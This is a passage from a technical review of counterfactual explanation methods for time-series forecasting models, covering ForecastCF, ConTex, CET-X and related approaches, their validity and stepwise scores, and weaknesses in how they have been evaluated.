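The studies also did not measure whether counterfactuals improve decisions. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* reports that clinicians find related explanations, such as saliency maps, "somewhat helpful", but mainly as reassurance, and seldom change a patient's treatment because of them. A convincing counterfactual could do harm by making a wrong label easier to believe, and a study that includes only correctly classified ECGs cannot detect this.

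The only study that tested prediction with counterfactuals used a single method, Native Guide. None of these studies varied validity, sparsity or plausibility one at a time, as Baer and colleagues did with the accuracy of heatmaps, so it is unknown how large an improvement in any of these scores must be for a reader to notice it.

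## Why may these methods and measures not transfer to forecasting?

A forecasting model reads the recent values of a series and predicts the next ones, such as a shop's sales on each of the next 12 days. The number of steps it predicts is its forecast horizon. A manager may want to know what would have to be different for the model to predict higher sales. Counterfactuals for classifiers answer a similar question, but researchers have studied the forecasting version much less. Kinjo called the problem underexplored in 2025, and Li and colleagues tested their policy method of November 2026 only on classification datasets.

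### What disappears with the classes

A forecaster outputs numbers instead of a label, and almost any change to its input changes those numbers slightly. A counterfactual search therefore has no change of label to show that it has succeeded, so the user has to specify the desired forecast, usually by setting a lower and an upper bound for every future step.

Several of the tools for classifiers also lose their meaning:

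- **The nearest unlike neighbour.** No training series belongs to "the other class". A program can look for one whose forecast lies inside the band, but it has to repeat the search for every new band and may find nothing.
- **Shapelets.** Ranking them by information gain requires labelled classes.
- **Saliency maps.** A class activation map is computed for one class. A forecaster with a horizon of 56 steps has 56 outputs, and an input value that raises the first may lower the last.
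- **The target-class distribution.** Some plausibility scores need real series of the target class, and a band doesn't come with such a group.

### ForecastCF: a band instead of a class

*Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) introduced ForecastCF, a gradient method that changes the past values until the forecast falls within the band.

To illustrate how ForecastCF works, suppose a simple forecaster extends the straight line through the last two values, a and b. Its next two forecasts are 2b − a and 3b − 2a. If a is 10 and b is 11, it predicts 12 and 13. The user wants both forecasts to lie between 10 and 12, so the second is too high.

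For a forecast ŷ with lower bound α and upper bound β, ForecastCF's loss is

v · [(ŷ − α)² + (ŷ − β)²]

The mask v is 0 for a forecast inside the band and 1 for one outside it, so the first forecast adds nothing to the loss and the second adds 3² + 1² = 10. The loss falls if a rises or b falls. One plain gradient step of size 0.01 changes a to 10.16 and b to 10.76, which changes the forecasts to 11.36 and 11.96. Both are now inside the band, so the search stops.

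The mask stops the loss from pulling a forecast toward the middle of the band once it is inside. The search therefore tends to stop just inside the edge, much as many classification methods stop just across the decision boundary. ForecastCF recalculates the mask after every step because all the forecasts depend on the same inputs, so correcting one can push another out of the band.

Unlike the Wachter objective, this loss has no distance term, so the counterfactual stays near the query only because the search starts there and stops early. That is enough for the straight-line forecaster, where the gradient points along the shortest route to the band, but with a neural network the gradient may not point that way.

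The optimiser settings also limit how far a counterfactual can move from the original series. Wang and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and at most 100 steps. Adam rarely moves a value by much more than the learning rate in one step, so a value could move by only about 0.1 in total, on a scale where the training data run from 0 to 1. This limit probably helps explain why ForecastCF's distances are small, and it would also cause failures when the target is far away.

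*Counterfactual Explanation-Based Cryptocurrency Price Prediction* (Luo and Yin, 2026) adds the missing term. Its method penalises the L1 or L2 distance from the query and the amount by which each forecast misses the band. The penalty for a forecast of 13 would then be 1 instead of 10, and neither term pulls the forecasts towards the middle of the band.

### Counting the valid steps

A forecast can be partly right, so Wang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no validity of a classifier with two scores. The validity ratio is the share of forecast steps inside the band, averaged over all counterfactuals. The stepwise validity AUC, or area under the curve, depends on how long each forecast stays inside the band from the first step onwards. With bounds of 10 and 12, three forecasts with the same ratio can differ completely on the second score:

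| Forecast | Validity ratio | Valid steps from the start | Stepwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 13, 11, 11 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 11, 11, 11, 13 | 3/4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 13, 11, 11, 11 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The stepwise score is the area under a curve that plots, for every t, the share of counterfactuals that are valid for at least the first t steps. In the table, the score is the number of consecutive valid steps from the start divided by the horizon.

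The formula printed in the ForecastCF paper instead counts the counterfactuals with a run of exactly t steps. The first two forecasts in the table and a perfect forecast would then all score 1/4. With a horizon of 56 steps, no method could score above 1/56, or about 0.02, but the paper reports scores of up to 0.98. The reported scores therefore fit a count of runs of at least t steps, which is also how Luo and Yin define the measure.

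Even with that correction, the maximum score may depend on the horizon. Luo and Yin report a stepwise score of 0.000 for every method when the horizon is a single step. This would happen if the code measured the area only between the first step and the last. A perfect method would then score 1 − 1/T for a horizon of T steps, which is 0.982 for 56 steps and 0.875 for eight. ForecastCF's score of 0.980 on a 56-step dataset, where its validity ratio was 1.000, fits this pattern. If this is right, stepwise scores for different horizons are not comparable. It would also explain part of the increase Wang and colleagues saw on some datasets when they lengthened the horizon.

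The right measure depends on the decision. A hospital that must react within the hour needs the early steps to be right. A manager planning next month's stock may not care about tomorrow, yet the stepwise score would be zero for a forecast that is wrong only about tomorrow.

Neither score measures the share of counterfactuals that meet the whole target, which would be closest to validity in classification. A ratio of 0.75 could mean that three quarters of the counterfactuals meet every bound and the rest meet none, or that each one fails on a quarter of its steps. Luo and Yin describe their validity of 92.4% for one model as the share of counterfactuals that satisfied the constraints, but their formula counts steps.

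### How the target affects the scores

Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF on six datasets: banking data, cash withdrawals, tourism, monthly financial series, share prices, and the blood pressure of cardiovascular patients. They trained four neural forecasters on each dataset and compared ForecastCF with two baselines. The retrieval baseline returned the training series whose actual continuation was closest to the middle of the band. The shift baseline multiplied the whole query by the desired percentage change. The table shows the results for N-Beats, one of the four forecasters, with the validity ratio first and the stepwise score second.

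| Dataset | Horizon | Retrieval | Shift | ForecastCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIF2016 (banking) | 12 | 0.53 / 0.29 | 0.36 / 0.06 | 0.70 / 0.57 |
| NN5 (cash withdrawals) | 56 | 0.89 / 0.38 | 0.66 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Tourism | 24 | 0.92 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.17 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| M4 Finance | 18 | 0.65 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.24 | 0.88 / 0.78 |
| SP500 (share prices) | 60 | 0.33 / 0.15 | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.88 / 0.73 |
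| MIMIC (blood pressure) | 8 | 0.63 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.93 / 0.77 |

ForecastCF beat both baselines on both scores in all 24 combinations of dataset and forecaster. But the retrieval baseline is weak because it chooses a series by the values that actually followed it, while the scores depend on the model's forecast. If the model forecasts that series badly, the forecast can fall outside the band. Native Guide has the same problem when an implementation picks neighbours by their true class instead of their predicted class.

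The targets in these experiments also depended on the query. Each target band started around the query's median, and its width was set by the median and standard deviation. A series with a median of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 could get a band from 0.4 to 0.6. A series with the same standard deviation but a median of 0.1 would get a band from 0.08 to 0.12, which is a fifth as wide and much harder to hit.

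Some targets were probably too easy to need a counterfactual. With the Seq2seq forecaster on NN5, ForecastCF reached a ratio of 0.995 while leaving 98% of values practically unchanged and moving the series by an average distance of only 0.012. With a different forecaster on the same dataset, the average distance was 0.503. Most of the Seq2seq forecasts must have been inside the band, or very close to it, before the search began. The paper does not report a score for the unchanged queries, which would have shown how many forecasts already met the target.

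When Wang and colleagues varied the target on the banking data, a larger desired change lowered both validity scores and increased the distance and the share of values changed. A wider target band raised validity and reduced the distance. Luo and Yin likewise found that validity fell with all four of their forecasters once the desired change reached 20% in either direction. A validity ratio of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the target was to reach.

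The ForecastCF paper uses the name "data manifold closeness" for two scores, the distance from the query and the share of values left unchanged. Both scores compare the counterfactual only with its own query, although the name suggests a measure of plausibility. Luo and Yin list plausibility among their criteria and measure it with the same two scores.

### ConTex: targets that do not depend on the query

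In *ConTex*, Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026) object to deriving targets from the query because this adapts the goal to the series and hides how difficult the desired outcome is. Instead, they set targets from the whole range of a model's forecasts. They place a horizontal band at the median forecast and adjust its width until about half of all existing forecast steps lie inside. They then move the band up to higher percentiles, and also use bands that slope upwards.

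The table shows the percentage of steps that met some of these targets before anyone changed the queries. The forecaster is DLinear, a simple linear model.

| Target | NN5 | Electricity | Tourism | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, horizontal | 48 | 51 | 53 | 50 |
| Median, rising | 27 | 22 | 15 | 49 |
| 80th percentile, horizontal | 20 | 7 | 4 | 41 |
| 95th percentile, horizontal | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 23 |

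This shows the difficulty but does not make it equal across datasets. At the 95th percentile, almost a quarter of the M4 steps already met the target, compared with 0.3% of the Tourism steps. In another of these calibrations, half of the Electricity steps were inside the median band, but only 29% of the forecasts stayed inside it throughout. For the rising band, 15% of the steps were inside, but no forecast stayed inside throughout.

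ConTex is a trained generator that works much like TimeX++. One part of the network takes the query as input, and another, the condition encoder, takes the current forecast and the target band's centre, width and slope. For every time step, the network outputs a mask m between 0 and 1 and a strength s, and the counterfactual is x + m · s. The training loss penalises forecasts far from the middle of the band, forecast steps outside it, large changes to the query and masks that spread over many time steps.

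Voets and colleagues combined four datasets with four forecasters for 16 test cases. They also strengthened the baselines. The retrieval baseline uses the model's forecasts instead of the real continuations, and the shift baseline moves the query's mean to the target level. The table averages their results over the 16 cases.

| Method | Validity ratio | Stepwise score | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
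| ForecastCF | 0.606 | 0.413 | 56% |
| Shift | 0.780 | 0.597 | 97% |
| Retrieval | 0.891 | 0.725 | 78% |
| ConTex | 0.910 | 0.820 | 36% |

ConTex's lead over retrieval is small on the validity ratio and clearer on the stepwise score. The paper's text exaggerates the stepwise lead by giving averages of 0.830 and 0.677, which do not match the individual results. On validity, ConTex beat ForecastCF in all 16 cases, but it beat retrieval in only eight, came within one percentage point of it in three and lost in five. The introduction wrongly credits ConTex with the best validity in all 16.

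ForecastCF beat an earlier version of the simple shift in every case in its own paper, but in this later comparison it had a lower validity ratio than the shift in every case. One likely reason is that ForecastCF searches in small steps from the query, which works well when the target band is nearby, and these bands often were not. But the shift was also better suited to its targets this time, and the datasets and forecasters were mostly different, so the experiments do not show how much each change contributed.

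Difficult targets also made ForecastCF slower. On NN5, it averaged 33 seconds per query for the horizontal median band and 108 seconds for the band at the 95th percentile. ConTex needed 5 to 70 minutes of training, depending on the dataset, and then took 0.007 seconds per query regardless of the target.

In a test with the N-HiTS forecaster, Voets and colleagues removed the condition encoder, so the network no longer received the target. This test gives the most useful result for judging the scores.

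| Dataset and version | Validity ratio | Distance from query | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN5, complete | 0.971 | 15.98 | 55% |
| NN5, no condition encoder | 0.346 | 7.69 | 32% |
| Tourism, complete | 0.764 | 11.07 | 48% |
| Tourism, no condition encoder | 0.138 | 1.46 | 7% |

A network with no information about the target scores much better on distance and sparsity because it makes fewer and smaller changes, which mostly fail. Classification has the same problem when averages include failed counterfactuals, but it is harder to correct in forecasting because success and failure are not clearly separated. To average only over successes, a researcher has to decide whether a forecast with 50 of 56 steps inside the band counts as a success.

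ConTex has no explicit plausibility constraint, as Voets and colleagues acknowledge, and they did not measure plausibility in their experiments. This weakens the comparison with retrieval, which returns a real series. With two of the four forecasters on NN5, ConTex's counterfactuals were further from the query than the retrieved series (16.0 against 14.6, and 19.2 against 17.4). ConTex changed fewer time steps in these cases, so it must have changed them by a lot, and the results do not show whether such values could occur.

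### A past that nobody can change

Wang and colleagues illustrate ForecastCF with 14 days of sales and a 12-day forecast. The counterfactual changes the past sales so that the model predicts growth, and they suggest that marketing or a price change could cause such changes. But because those 14 days have already passed, a manager can't use the counterfactual to decide what to do tomorrow. It only shows which past sales pattern would have made the model predict growth.

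Meyer (2025), in *Applying Counterfactual Explanations and Multivariate Forecasting to Medical Prediction Tasks*, makes this objection for medicine and changes the future instead. The method first forecasts both a patient's blood glucose and the exogenous variables that affect it, such as insulin, carbohydrates and exercise. It then adjusts the future exogenous values until the glucose forecast fits a safe band. Three constraints keep the plan realistic:

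- Every value must stay within a permitted range.
- A penalty grows with the distance to the most similar sequence in past data.
- Another penalty discourages changes at times when the patient could not act, for example when there is no meal.

On a dataset of people with type 1 diabetes, the best forecaster's counterfactuals met the clinical constraints 78% of the time and changed the inputs by 1.5% on average. Meyer warns that a bad forecast can lead to misleading advice. This risk is greater than in classification, because the recommendation depends on the model correctly predicting something that has not happened yet. In the ConTex experiments on NN5, the forecasts had average errors of 22% to 24%, so the real values may fall outside a narrow band even when the forecast is inside it.

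### CET-X: changing the outside influences

CET-X, Kinjo's method, also leaves the target series alone and changes exogenous variables such as advertising. It minimises

Σ wₜ · (target − forecast)² + λ · d(z′, z)

Here z contains the original exogenous values, z′ contains the changed ones, and the weight wₜ sets how much each step matters. The objective is close to the Wachter objective, with a path of target values in place of a target probability. Because the user gives exact values instead of a band, validity is a matter of degree. Kinjo reports the first sum as the validity score, and lower is better.

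The model forecasts recursively, using each forecast as an input for the next. In one of Kinjo's simulations, the next value is 0.6 times the current value, plus 0.2 times one exogenous variable, plus 0.5 times another. Raising the second variable by 1 for a single step raises the next three values by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.18. CET-X's changes matched this structure. On average, it changed the second variable about 2.4 times as much as the first, and it changed recent values more than older ones.

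Errors carry forward in the same way. If one forecast is too high by 1, the next is too high by 0.6 even if the model makes no new error. Kinjo gives this build-up of errors as one reason for changing only the most recent steps. Another is that advice about the last three months is easier to use than advice about the last ten years.

Some inputs, such as the weather, are beyond anyone's control. CET-X lets the user restrict the search to variables that a company can set, and give each one a cost. A similar restriction in a classifier's counterfactual would keep certain channels unchanged.

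Kinjo also proposes a smoothness score, because companies can rarely change prices or budgets abruptly. It adds up the absolute differences between consecutive changes. A price that goes 10, 12, 10, 12 changes by 2, −2 and 2, which gives a score of 4 + 4 = 8. Prices that go 10, 11, 12, 13 and 10, 110, 210, 310 both score 0, the best possible score, because the score penalises changes in slope rather than steepness. It also ignores the jump between the last unchanged value and the first changed one.

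Despite its practical aim, CET-X as tested explains past periods. It can measure how far a counterfactual departs from last quarter's advertising figures because those figures exist. Next quarter has no actual figures yet, so Kinjo suggests comparing with the latest value, a recent average or a forecast of the exogenous variable. The choice affects the distance. For example, if a company spent 100 last month and 80 a month on average, a plan to spend 120 is a change of 20 from the latest value but 40 from the average.

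In the real-data example, CET-X explained five years of monthly Google searches for sake, using searches for Japanese cuisine and hot pot as the exogenous variables. The counterfactual raised both, and Kinjo concludes that promoting Japanese cuisine over a long period would increase sake sales. The data do not support this conclusion, because they cover only 61 months and include searches but no sales. Sake and hot pot searches also share a seasonal pattern, so the model may be using hot pot searches as an indicator of the time of year.

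### Searching among plausible futures

In *Navigating Time's Possibilities*, Zuin and Veloso (2024) restrict the search for counterfactuals to futures that could follow from the present. They worked with a Brazilian food company whose production depends on a stable vacuum. Sensors record 33 variables every three seconds, and the model predicts the pressure 30 seconds ahead. If the pressure rises too far, the vacuum breaks and the food can take on unwanted odours.

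Their method works as follows:

1. Test which variables help to predict each other. One variable "Granger-causes" another if its past improves the prediction of the other. Such a link can also come from a shared cause.
2. Train models that predict quantiles for each variable. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is a value that the variable should stay below 90% of the time.
3. Use a genetic algorithm to choose a quantile for every variable at every future step. These choices produce a complete future, from which the main model forecasts the pressure.
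4. Score each future on its distance from the wanted pressure, its similarity to the present and its likelihood.

Every candidate value comes from a predicted range, which builds plausibility into the search. For one variable, that range was 1.84 to 1.98 at 15 seconds ahead. However, the algorithm chooses the quantiles separately, so it could combine values that are each common but rarely occur together. The likelihood score may not detect such combinations, because it reflects how far each chosen quantile is from the median.

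In the main example, the pressure was dangerously high and the researchers asked for a future with a pressure of 5.0 pascals. The algorithm found one with 5.87 pascals. The researchers count this as a success because it lies between 4 and 6, although elsewhere they give the tolerance as 5%, which would allow only 4.75 to 5.25. They put the scenario's likelihood at 42.9%, but because of how they calculate it, this should not be read as a 43% chance that the vacuum will recover. The search met its constraints in 28 of 30 runs.

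The main model also tended to underestimate extreme values, especially when the training data contained few of them. It is therefore least reliable for near-breaks of the vacuum, the extreme events for which the engineers most need it. Zuin and Veloso found no strong baseline to compare with, so the case is better evidence that the method can produce usable scenarios than that it outperforms other methods.

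### What does transfer

A band can turn a forecaster into a classifier with two classes, "inside" and "outside". This works best when the question is simple. *MetaPlate*, a system that suggests changes to a meal, checks only whether the forecast of blood glucose after eating stays at or below 140 mg/dL. *MetaPlate* (2026) could therefore compare its method directly with the Wachter objective and with DiCE, a method for tabular data. Its suggestions met the target 66% of the time, compared with 54% for the Wachter objective and 50% for DiCE.

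If forecasts inside the band and forecasts outside it are treated as two classes, Native Guide could also work, using a series whose whole forecast lies inside the band as the neighbour. The counterfactual is certain to be valid only if such a series exists. Voets and colleagues found none for the rising median band on the Electricity data, and users are most likely to ask about unusual targets. Researchers could also mine shapelets that separate the series inside the band from those outside, but they would have to repeat the search for each new band.

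The general search strategies transfer more easily. ForecastCF uses gradients, Zuin and Veloso use evolutionary search, and ConTex uses a trained mask. These strategies don't need classes, though each needs a different definition of success.

When a method edits the past, scores that only compare the query with the counterfactual also transfer. These include L1 and L2 distance, the number of changed segments and the threshold for invisible changes. The sensitivity test transfers if it checks whether the forecast stays inside the band instead of whether the class stays the same.

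Outlier detectors can be trained on all series together, without classes, so they could provide the plausibility scores that the ForecastCF and ConTex experiments lack. If a method also changes exogenous variables, the detector would have to cover those too. For example, a detector trained only on sales would miss an unrealistic advertising budget.
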